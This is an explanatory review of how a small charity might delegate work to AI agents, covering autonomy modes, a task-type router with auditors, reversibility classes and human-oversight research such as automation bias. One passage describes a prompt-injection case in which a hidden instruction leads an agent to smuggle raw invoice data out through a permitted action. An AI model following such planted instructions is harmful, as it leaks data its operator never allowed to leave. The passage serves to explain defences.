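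An AI agent also accepts instructions at any level of detail. The charity's manager can write "clean up last year's records", or can add that the agent should merge only records that share an email address and a date of birth. But the manager and the agent may break "clean up" into different subtasks. The manager may be thinking of fixing spelling mistakes while the agent plans to delete records. A play would settle the subtasks in advance, but somebody would have to write the plays.

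Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a delegation interface in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*. They used RoboFlag, a game in which a person supervises several robots, and found that the interface improved performance. The National Academies report that playbooks also reduced workload, even in unpredictable conditions and in situations the plays weren't designed for. They list the effect on situation awareness as a research gap.

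In an experiment that O'Hara and Higgins review, Shaw and colleagues gave students three simulated drones to control. One condition allowed only manual control, another added automated scripts, and a third added fully autonomous operation with human approval for weapons. The more options students had, the better they tracked targets. When something happened that the automation couldn't handle, they took manual control of the affected part and raised the automation elsewhere. But they handled these events no better than students who had only manual control. O'Hara and Higgins point out that the design can't separate the benefit of choosing a level from the benefit of having any automation.

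### What happens when control changes hands

Briefly returning a task to a person can have a lasting benefit. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people fly a simulator for three 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines, and they were supposed to notice when the automation failed. Halfway through the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. Control groups left the task automated throughout.

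All the groups were poor at detecting failures during the first 40 minutes. Both groups that then switched to manual work for ten minutes detected significantly more failures once the automation resumed. The fixed schedule and the performance trigger both worked, so the manual practice may have mattered more than the signal. For the charity, this suggests sending some routine edits to the manager now and then, even if the auditor handles them well. But the experiment lasted only 90 minutes, so it doesn't show how often the manager would need to do this over a year.

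Other experiments support timing automation to a person's workload. In a study that O'Hara and Higgins describe, Sebok and colleagues gave people automated help with a tracking task when their brain activity indicated a high workload. A control group received the same help on the same schedule, regardless of its own workload. The group whose help matched its workload tracked better and reported less effort. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with manual work, because both groups had the same amount of automation. Hilburn and colleagues similarly found that a tool that advised military air traffic controllers on descent paths reduced workload more when it appeared only in heavy traffic than when it was always on.

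Switching can itself hurt performance. Di Nocera and colleagues varied the automation while students played Tetris, and found that a change in either direction disrupted the mental rotation the game requires. Their switches followed a schedule, so some probably came at bad moments. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues found that switching hurt performance when people supervising a ground robot were already busy, which is when a workload trigger would be most likely to switch. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) also warns that changing people's role from active controller to passive monitor can cause problems, especially if they remain responsible for the outcome.

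### Operator or machine?

Direct comparisons tend to favour letting the operator change the level of automation. In an experiment by Kidwell and colleagues, summarised by O'Hara and Higgins, students supervised several autonomous vehicles with low, medium or high automation. Either the students requested changes to the level, or the software changed it based on their performance. Students who requested the changes performed better and felt more confident, but also had a higher workload.

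Li and colleagues tested a combination of operator commands and a performance trigger. Students moved a simulated robot arm, and either they or the software could change the level of automation, but the students could override the software. This generally led to better performance and lower workload than a fixed level or either trigger alone. When asked about the two triggers separately, the students preferred giving commands, partly because unexpected changes had sometimes confused them.

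The National Academies cite a 2021 review in which Calhoun found that adaptable automation generally did better than adaptive automation on workload, performance and preference, but cautioned that there were few studies. The workload finding conflicts with Kidwell's result, so the extra effort of switching by hand probably depends a good deal on the interface.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies and found that flexible automation reduced workload by about half a standard deviation and improved performance by about a third of one. Those averages don't show whether the operator or the machine should change the level of automation, because they combine systems where the operator controls it with systems where the machine does. They also mix comparisons with manual work and comparisons with fixed automation. Johnson reports that triggers based on the operator's state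 worked best and performance triggers worst, but gives no separate figures. Two of the workload studies the review discusses are missing from its reference list, which is a reason for some caution about the numbers. Johnson also describes work by Sauer and colleagues in which performance triggers sometimes increased anxiety and fatigue, perhaps because people experienced the switch as a correction.

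People who can change an agent's level of autonomy don't always do it. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) cites a study by Alan and colleagues in which software helped people switch between electricity tariffs. Half of the participants moved to a semi-autonomous setting, the rest stayed at the lowest level, and nobody chose full autonomy. In the 2024 paper's own experiment, 50 people worked with an AI agent in a simulated office, sorting documents and accepting deliveries. Teams did better when the agent adjusted its autonomy to the situation than when its level was fixed. This supports flexible autonomy, but it doesn't show that the agent should control the level, because the experiment didn't test letting participants control it.

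On this evidence, the best starting point is to let the machine propose or make changes in autonomy level and make it easy for the operator to reverse them. But most of the experiments used students and short vehicle simulations, which are quite different from the situation of an office manager who delegates work and then goes to a meeting.

### Where a task-type router fits

A router that picks the mode by task type, as Gu's does, is adaptive because the machine makes the choice. Its trigger is closest to a critical event, since it responds to the task, not to how busy or attentive the operator is. If the operator may override the task label, the router becomes mixed-initiative.

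The operator's control through the override depends on when they see the label. If the router shows the label before the work starts and leaves time to object, the operator can veto the mode. If the label appears only in a log, the router is still adaptive in practice. A router that waits for the operator to confirm every label comes closest to adaptable automation, but it adds forty prompts for forty tasks.

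Changing a label is also an awkward way to change a mode. A manager who wants an auditor for one particular edit would have to label it as a different type of task. Gu's rule picks the auditor by its record on the labeled type, so the false label could bring in the wrong auditor. A separate control for the mode would avoid this.

Standing rules can reduce overrides. Friday's users could forbid it from acting alone in chosen situations, and some banned it from moving meetings to lunchtime. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for uncrewed naval vessels, though it is still only a concept. Before a mission, the crew could lock critical tasks to human approval, and nobody could switch those tasks to autonomous mode until the mission ended. The charity's manager could lock deletions to supervised mode in the same way and let the router handle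 everything else. The lock should apply to the delete command itself, so that a mislabeled task can't get around it.

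## How does primary-plus-auditor routing work?

For each task, Gu's router chooses a primary model and decides whether an auditor will check its work. It bases both choices on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and pick the better one or declare a tie. The data cover 20 models and include only single-turn prompts, where each model gives one answer to one question.

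### From votes to a rule

The router first needs a list of task types. A text encoder turns each prompt into a string of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a second program compresses the strings. The K-means algorithm then sorts the prompts into 30 groups by placing a centre for each group so as to minimise the total squared distance between the prompts and their nearest centres. Each group is a task type, which a designer can label with its most frequent keywords.

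For each type c, the router calculates a win rate for every model m and a single tie rate:

w(m, c) = votes for model m on type c ÷ comparisons involving m on type c

d(c) = ties on type c ÷ all comparisons on type c

The model with the highest win rate on that type becomes the primary. If the tie rate exceeds a threshold, τ, the model with the second-highest win rate becomes the auditor. The reasoning is that frequent ties signal disagreement or ambiguity, which makes a second opinion worthwhile. Gu gives no value for τ, so each designer has to choose one.

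The operator sees most of this happen:

1. The router shows the task type it has predicted, with a reason and a confidence level, and the operator can change it.
2. The router picks the primary and, above the threshold, the auditor. It may also ask one clarifying question, or require sources or a step-by-step plan.
3. The operator sees why the router chose this arrangement, including the win rate and the tie rate.
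4. A log records the label, the models, the tie rate, the safeguards and any later repair or handover.
5. The primary does the work, and the auditor may check it.

The audit in the last step is optional even above the threshold. The algorithm also doesn't specify whether the auditor can block the work, correct it or only comment. No branch waits for the operator's approval, so the rule can lead to autonomous or audited mode but never to supervised mode.

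### An example with two task types

Suppose the charity's manager wants thank-you letters for donors and a script that finds and deletes duplicate records. The router has three models and a threshold of 0.20. For each task type it has 600 votes, 200 for each pair of models, so every model appears in 400 comparisons. The counts are invented.

| | Thank-you letters | Scripts that delete records |
| :-- | --: | --: |
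| Ties | 192 of 600 | 60 of 600 |
| Tie rate | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Wins for model A | 170 of 400 (0.425) | 180 of 400 (0.450) |
| Wins for model B | 150 of 400 (0.375) | 270 of 400 (0.675) |
| Wins for model C | 88 of 400 (0.220) | 90 of 400 (0.225) |
| Primary | A | B |
| Auditor | B | None |

The letters go to an auditor and the deletion scripts don't, because voters often couldn't choose between two pleasant letters but usually agreed on which script was better. The voters only compared scripts on a screen, so their agreement doesn't measure how often the better script is wrong or what the charity loses when it is.

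Suppose A spoils one letter in ten, and each spoiled letter does 1 point of harm. B's script goes wrong only once in fifty runs, but each failure does 100 points of harm because nobody has a backup. The expected harm is then 0.1 points per letter and 2 points per script run. The rule assigns the auditor to the letters, even though an auditor that caught half of all mistakes would prevent twenty times as much harm per task on the scripts.

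### What the tests measured

Gu ran two tests of whether task types improve predictions. The first predicted the outcome of a vote (A wins, B wins, a tie or an invalid vote) from the two models' identities, the task type and a numerical comparison of their answers. The predictor was right 54.8% of the time with task types and 54.1% without them. The second test predicted a prompt's difficulty on a scale of 1 to 10. Including task types reduced the mean squared error from 2.567 to 2.463, so a typical error shrank from about 1.60 points to 1.57.

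These gains are small and reported without margins of error. Adding a routine guard against overfitting raised the vote predictor's accuracy from 54.3% to 54.8%, nearly as much as adding the task types did.

The vote test also can't support the choice of primary. The predictor adds up its inputs, so a task type shifts the odds by the same amount whichever two models are competing. It could learn that letters end in ties more often than scripts do, but not that model A is better at letters and model B is better at scripts, which is the pattern the router relies on. A separate map of win rates shows different leaders on different task types, but with 20 models and 30 types, some of those differences are probably luck. The predictor also used both models' answers, while a router has to pick a model before there are any answers.

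None of this tests the delegation rule. Gu didn't route any tasks, have an auditor check any work, or show users the labels and reasons.

Larger studies of routing suggest that routing by task type can't help much, however well a designer defines the types. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets and found that most performed about equally well, and that several, including commercial ones, failed to reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores: 68.0 for the best single model, about 72 for the best routers, and 91.6 for a perfect choice of model on every question. Choosing the best model for each dataset, even with hindsight, scored only 73.1. If a dataset is roughly comparable to a task type, most of the possible gain comes from choosing different models for questions of the same type.

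The closest test on agents had a similar result. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an agent hand parts of its task to other models, with or without a profile of what each model was good at. When the agent could look up profiles as it worked, the share of handovers that went to the best-suited model rose from 14.2% to 29.5%, but the quality of the finished work barely changed. One reason may be that handovers were rare. Without profiles, agents made fewer than one handover for every two tasks, even on the benchmark where they delegated most.

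### How good is a win rate?

Routing by measured results is still much better than routing by the models' own quality claims. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten models, three of which overstated their quality. A router that used these claims always chose one of those three, and its average quality was 0.55, against 0.68 for choosing at random. In a trial with real models on ten tasks, routing by claims also did worse than random choice, scoring 8.90 out of 10 against 9.30.

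A measured win rate can mislead when it is based on few votes. A model that won 9 of 10 comparisons outranks one that won 850 of 1,000, though there is much less evidence for it. *CADMAS-CTX* (2026) subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, so that an agent hands over work only when another model looks better and there is enough evidence to say so. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a stable ranking for one category takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so 30 categories would take at least 90,000. It instead trains a model to predict a separate ranking for each prompt, and a router that used these rankings reached first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025.

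The win rate also depends on the opponents, so a model that mostly faced weak ones will have a high win rate. Frick and colleagues correct for this with a standard statistical model of paired contests, but the simple fraction in the delegation rule does not.

### What a tie means

The tie rate is the weaker of the two numbers, because a voter may call a tie when both answers are good or when both are bad. Chatbot Arena has a separate button for each case. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, report that "both are bad" made up 17.1% of the votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. The data behind the delegation rule have labels only for a win, a tie and an invalid vote, and Gu doesn't say where the "both are bad" votes went. If they count as ties, the tie rate combines tasks that every model does well and tasks that every model fails.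 If they count as invalid, the tie rate leaves out shared failures, which the operator most needs to be warned about.

Counting "both are bad" votes as ties would also make any fixed threshold unreliable, because voters became harder to please. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models that didn't change between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while ordinary ties showed no such trend. At that pace, the tie rate for the deletion scripts would pass the 0.20 threshold in about six months, and the router would add an auditor even though neither the scripts nor the models had changed.

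A high tie rate can even be a sign that a task is easy, which would leave an auditor little to do. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, presumably because both models gave the right answer.

Researchers disagree about whether ties also show that two models are equally good. Tang and colleagues found almost no link between draws and how close the models' ratings were. However, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models, rising to 21.1% for nearly even pairs. The studies may define ties differently, since draws made up 30–40% of the votes that Tang and colleagues examined. If closely matched models do tie more often, the tie rate partly reflects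 which models the website paired. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site deliberately concentrated its votes on pairs with similar performance.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure disagreement more directly. They give the primary's actual answer to a second model and calculate how improbable that model rates each word. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a random wrong answer scored as more suspicious than a random right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% using the primary's own uncertainty and 50% by guessing. The models were small, but this score is calculated for each answer, whereas a tie rate is the same for every task of a given type.

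Even a perfect measure of disagreement would not measure harm. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists uncertainty, criticality and reversibility as separate characteristics of a task, and gives deleting a database as an example of an irreversible task that needs stricter limits. The tie rate covers uncertainty at best. It is also based on people's judgments of text, so it includes no information about what happened after somebody ran the script.

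### Is the runner-up a good auditor?

The second-best model at writing scripts isn't necessarily good at finding faults in them. It may also be too similar to the primary. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models that solve problems well were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or from another model in the same family. Checking across families had the greatest potential benefit. The delegation rule ignores families, so two versions of one company's model could be chosen as primary and auditor.

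A different model isn't automatically a better auditor. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 pieces of code and writing that contained 150 planted errors. A top-tier model from another company did not do significantly better than the original model reviewing its own work in a fresh session, and a lightweight model offered no advantage. However, the top-tier model and the original found partly different errors. One review by each found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original found 42.7%. The difference between the mixed pair and two reviews by the top-tier model could be due to chance, so some of the benefit may come from that model's ability rather than from its being different. It would make sense for a router to choose an auditor by its record of catching the particular primary's mistakes, which Chatbot Arena votes don't measure.

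### Routing by subtask

A request such as "clean up last year's records" includes reading, matching, drafting and deleting, and a router that works by task type gives them all the same primary and the same mode. Arya and Jain (2026), in *Partial Routing*, divide the work more finely. A strong lead model takes the task and hands some subtasks to a cheaper worker. From past runs in which each model worked alone, they estimate how much money the worker would save on each kind of subtask and how far the quality would fall, and combine the two:

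score = δ × saving − (1 − δ) × quality risk

The quality risk is halfway between the average and worst drops in quality, and δ sets how much the savings count. The lead hands over a subtask that scores 0.15 or more, keeps one that scores −0.15 or less, and decides case by case in between. For the server-side code of a web application, the saving was 0.77 and the quality risk 0.34. The score is −0.23 when δ is 0.10, so the lead keeps the work, but rises to 0.49 when δ is 0.75, so the lead hands it to the worker.

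On ten web applications, this method scored 78.5 out of 100, compared with 70.2 for the lead alone. A router that picked one model for each whole task scored 71.0, even though it was given both models' results in advance. Routing parts of a task can therefore improve scores where routing whole tasks barely does. A lead with no guidance about what to delegate still scored 75.6, so much of the gain came from delegating at all.

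"Risk" in this formula means lower quality, so a botched deletion and an ugly web page could get the same score. Arya and Jain mention that a team may want to keep sensitive code, such as login code, with the lead regardless of the savings. The formula has no term for consequences, so that exception comes from a person's judgement.

### Routing by action

The remaining option is to judge each action by what would happen if it were a mistake. Deployed auditors such as those in Claude Code and Codex already judge single actions. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes of action, each with a default rule. The examples in the table apply these classes to the charity.

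| Class | Can someone undo it? | Default rule | Example |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| R0 | Nothing to undo | Act | Read a donor file |
| R1 | Yes, exactly | Act, then notify | Edit a private summary that has a saved earlier version |
| R2 | Nearly, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or spend from an approved budget | Order printed letters that the charity can cancel for a fee |
| R3 | Only with outside help or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Change who can open the database |
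| R4 | No | Never act alone | Email the donors |

The class depends on the details of the action as well as on the tool. The deletion script is in R4 if there is no backup, but could be in R1 if the agent saves the records first and can restore them. An action the classifier doesn't recognise goes into R4. Under these rules, the deletion script gets a check whatever its tie rate, and the thank-you letters need none until the agent tries to send them.

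A backup offers less protection than it seems to, because restoring it can erase later changes. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that somebody had since edited, they lost the newer edits in every test. If a colleague corrects ten addresses after the script runs, restoring last night's backup of the database loses those corrections.

They also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where their system would have stopped to ask. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. Their system would have stopped all 29, while a simple rule of asking before the agent changes anything would have stopped 18. On 1,209 harmless runs, the system would have asked 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times. But the system lost all 11 of its extra catches when the researchers treated visits to web pages as ordinary reading instead of possible data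 leaks. So the replay is good evidence for watching where data can go, but it doesn't show that five classes work better than two, or that they reduce the number of prompts the operator gets.

Someone also has to assign the classes. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with AI assistance, and when one of them later reviewed 148 of the labels, also with AI assistance, only 75 of the ratings matched. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a trade-off in which coarse categories block safe actions and fine ones are a burden to maintain. It sorts actions by impact as well as reversibility, which helps with reversible actions that do damage before someone undoes them. *POLAR* (2026) replaces fixed classes with a graded score for each action. It also works out the steps that would reverse the action, so that whoever approves it can inspect those steps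 first.

The evidence favours choosing the primary separately from deciding who, if anyone, checks its work, although the delegation rule makes both choices together. Past results by task type, or better by subtask, are a reasonable basis for choosing the primary, and a poor choice mostly lowers the quality of the work. Whether an auditor, the operator or no one checks the work should depend more on the possible effects of each action. The tie rate could still help decide which low-stakes drafts to review.

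Checking actions one at a time can miss a breach that depends on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an outside accountant only the totals from a set of invoices. A hidden instruction leads it to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and a few steps later it asks to send that file to the accountant. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and the action is a breach only because of what the agent put in the file earlier. To catch it, a router has to track where each file's contents came from and compare that with what the operator originally allowed.

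## Do people stay alert when automation does more of the work?

A router can send a deletion to the charity's manager for approval, but this check depends on the manager's attention. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people's attention and skill tend to fade as automation improves. Designers automate what they know how to and leave people an arbitrary collection of other tasks, including rare emergencies. Emergencies are the hardest part of the job, and people now face them without the routine work that kept them in practice.

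Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Someone who has only watched the automation for a year may be a beginner again, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to learn this, which is longer than an emergency allows.

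Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The computer usually has the job because it decides faster or better than a person, so the person monitoring it can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most operator training.

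This is an argument from examples, and a manager dealing with a donor database has more time to think than an operator whose plant is overheating. But Bainbridge also worried that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors wouldn't have. Similarly, a manager who has cleaned up the donor records by hand for ten years knows which donors share a name, but a successor who has always delegated the job may not.

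### Complacency, automation bias and lost awareness

Complacency, automation bias and loss of situation awareness can each make a person miss an error, in different ways. A complacent person looks too rarely or not at all. A person with automation bias uses the machine's output as a shortcut in place of their own search and judgement. This leads to omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Loss of situation awareness can affect even someone who looks carefully and doesn't trust the machine, because they may lack the context to interpret what is on the screen if they took no part in the earlier decisions.

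Suppose the charity's agent lists a father and son as duplicates. A complacent manager approves the list without reading it because the last twenty lists were fine. A manager with automation bias sees that the two records have different dates of birth but still accepts the agent's label. A manager who has lost situation awareness reads every line but doesn't know that the agent overwrote one of the dates an hour ago, so nothing looks wrong.

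Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they considered the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. They had 40 people use a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored a set of gauges and corrected faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about twenty minutes, the people with constant reliability were much worse than the others at noticing faults the automation missed.

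*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier account of this work, describes an experiment with 24 people. Each ten-minute block had sixteen faults, of which the automation caught fourteen at the high setting and nine at the low one. People whose automation varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people whose automation stayed at one setting, high or low, continued to catch few. So people relaxed even when the automation missed seven faults in sixteen, provided that it was consistent. When the automation shut down for the last twenty minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the other group.

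The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task. People were then very good at noticing faults the automation had missed, whatever its pattern of reliability. Complacency in these experiments therefore seems to depend on having something else to do. This is a problem for delegation, because a manager hands work to an agent in order to do something else.

Short spells of automation may do little harm. In another 1992 experiment, Parasuraman and his co-authors automated one of three tasks for ten minutes and then gave it back, and did this four times. Automating one task generally improved people's performance on the others, though this benefit disappeared with practice, and people did no worse on the automated task when it returned to them. Each group had only six people, and ten minutes is much shorter than a month of delegated work.

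### Following an aid that is sometimes wrong

People can be less careful with an automated aid than without one, even if they know it makes mistakes. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students had to respond to 100 events on a simulated flight display. Half of them had an aid that announced the events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions six other times.

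Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Overestimating the aid's reliability doesn't explain these errors, since the students guessed that it announced about 81% of events when the real figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken some of the responsibility off them made more errors.

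Students with the aid still did better overall, giving 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about six on the twelve that it got wrong. This is a net gain if all mistakes are equally serious, but the students would be better off without the aid if a mistake on one of the twelve did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the 88. Deleting a real donor's record is easily that much worse than leaving a duplicate in place.

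### Taking over after a failure

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how well people take over when automation fails. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend decisions, and then had the system fail. The more the system had been doing, the worse people coped with the failure and the less they understood the situation. People who had kept part of the decision did better than those under full automation. The National Academies cite this study on the causes of this "out-of-the-loop" problem, which they attribute to poor monitoring, poor feedback from the machine and less involvement in the task. They also caution that intermediate levels of automation improve awareness, but usually not enough to solve the problem.

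Single experiments on this question disagree, so Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. In each experiment they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, counting both a higher level and a later stage as more automation. They then calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, between automation and each outcome. If there are no ties:

tau = (pairs where more automation went with a higher score − pairs where it went with a lower score) ÷ all pairs

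| Outcome | Average tau | One-sided p-value |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation fails | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 0.049 |

More automation was associated with better performance in routine operation and worse performance after a failure. The National Academies call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. The benefits are much better established than the losses. A tau of −0.34 is a tendency with many exceptions. In an experiment with four levels of automation, and so six pairs to compare, it roughly means that the more automated condition did worse in four pairs and better in two. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a failure. The p-values are one-sided, and neither the failure result nor the awareness result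 would reach the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-sided test.

The losses seemed most likely when automation went from analysing information (the second of the four stages) to choosing an action (the third), plausibly because someone who still has to choose also has to understand the situation. All three modes of an AI agent go past that point, because the agent chooses the action even in supervised mode. Leaving the manager to decide which possible duplicates to merge would keep that choice with a person.

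Frequent switching between modes may not restore awareness either. According to the National Academies, Kaber and Endsley found in 2004 that the level of automation mainly affected situation awareness, while the share of time spent under automation mainly affected workload. If that holds for agents, a router that alternates between modes could reduce the manager's workload without much improving their understanding of what the agent is doing.

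### The evidence from nuclear control rooms

Experts doing realistic work may not show the same losses. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack predictions with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator and didn't find the predicted trade-off. They had already lost some confidence in such predictions by 2018, when their *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* presented four studies "on the road to disillusionment".

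Jamieson and Skraaning object on broader grounds than the result of one experiment. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from laboratory data. They would rather study complex work directly and draw design principles from what they find.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply that the experiment's simulation, measures and results can't support such a strong conclusion. As their title indicates, they accept that the degree of automation had no effect in this simulator but deny that the experiment properly tested their prediction. Failing to find an effect is also weaker than showing there is none, unless the analysis measures how strongly the data favour "no effect".

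Both sides could be partly right. Years of training may protect reactor operators from losses that appear in a simple simulation within twenty minutes. The charity's manager knows the donors well but has no training in overseeing agents, so it is hard to say which group is the better comparison. Drivers also have little training as monitors. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier studies of partly automated cars as mixed, with some finding a marked increase in glances away from the road and others finding about the same workload as in manual driving.

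The failures in the meta-analysis also differ from most failures of AI agents, because the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. An agent that merges a father and son keeps working and reports that it has finished. For that kind of error, the experiments on missed faults and wrong instructions are a better guide than the ones on taking over a task.

### What a second checker does to the first

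Adding a second checker, human or machine, should let fewer errors through, because both checkers would have to miss the same one. If they work independently, the share of errors both miss is the product of their miss rates. But people may try less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with two-person crews in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). They had 144 students use the same flight display and fallible aid as in the earlier experiment, with 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Both students in a pair had to watch for problems, but only the pilot could respond on the controls. The co-pilot also had a sheet of multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

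Adding a second person made no significant difference. Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Two independent observers who each missed 1.85 events would together have missed only about 0.6. The multiplication problems probably made the co-pilot a weaker check than a colleague with no other task, though real colleagues usually have other work too.

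Training mattered more than the number of people. Students who learned about automation bias beforehand followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions from the aid, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could check it. Telling students that they must check the aid had no clear effect, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction. No kind of training reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid didn't announce them. Knowing about automation bias apparently helps people question the advice they receive, but doesn't help them notice when advice is missing.

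A similar effect can occur when the first checker is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received pictures in which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot's marks were perfect for the first 240 pictures, but it missed five defects in the last 80. Students who worked after the robot found 3.30 of those five on average, while students who worked alone found 4.23.

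The two groups seemed to put in the same effort. The pictures were blurred, and students moved a small, sharp window across them, so the software could record where they looked and for how long. Both groups uncovered roughly 90% of each picture, took about the same time, and said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the result. Cymek and colleagues suspect that students with the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a record of how long an operator spent on each prompt might not show that their checking had got worse.

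Another possible explanation is that people search less well for something they have stopped expecting, regardless of who else has checked. Students working alone had real defects to find throughout, but students working after the robot had gone through 240 pictures without finding anything new. The evidence is also fairly weak, because the difference between the groups is statistically significant in a one-sided test but would not be in a two-sided one. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people filled gift bags alone or with a partner, and their measured performance did not drop when they worked beside a robot.

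In *Lean back or lean in?*, a student working with the robot still did far better than a student working alone. The robot missed 5 of the 96 defects, and the students working with it missed about a third of those 5. If they left the robot's correct marks in place, about 1.7 defects got past both, compared with about 19 for a student working alone. If they had been as attentive as the students working alone, about 0.8 would have got past both. The lapse in attention roughly doubled the number of missed defects but removed only a small part of the robot's benefit.

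### What this predicts for audited mode

None of these experiments involved an AI agent and an auditor, so applying the results to audited mode involves some guesswork. When actions go ahead as soon as the auditor approves them, the manager's attention hardly matters, and the share of errors missed is the auditor's miss rate.

The manager may still look over finished work, read a log or spot-check some edits. The robot experiment suggests that these checks will be less thorough with an auditor than without one, particularly after a long run without errors. Using an auditor is usually still worthwhile, because a decent one catches far more errors than the manager misses through inattention. The exception is errors that the auditor can't recognise. An auditor that has no way of knowing that two donors are father and son will pass every such merger, and the less attentive manager is likely to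 catch fewer of them than if there were no auditor.

When the auditor passes an action on to the manager, the warning may make the manager look at it more closely. But if the auditor also recommends a decision, Skitka's results suggest that many managers will follow the recommendation even when the record on the screen contradicts it. The auditor could give its reason for concern without recommending a decision, though none of these studies tested that.

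### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people oversee agents badly and that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the job itself makes people worse at it.

They argue that because nobody can list or test everything an agent might do, someone has to judge its actions while it works. This usually falls to the user, who has to follow plans, tool calls and reports that appear faster than anyone can read them. When decisions become routine, people tend to rely on quick judgements, and they don't easily switch to careful analysis in the middle of a task. The more they delegate, the less they practise the analysis that oversight needs. People who start using agents while they are still learning a job may never acquire that skill.

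Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems partly on users' reactions. A tired user tends to approve a plan that is confident and easy to skim, so if developers count that approval as success, they will train agents to produce more such plans. The next user then has even less reason to look closely. Developers can cause this without intending to, simply by treating approval as evidence of careful checking.

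Mitchell and her co-authors answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing too fast for people to learn their weaknesses. This shows that adapting will be hard but doesn't rule it out, and the results from nuclear operators give some reason to think that trained people can manage.

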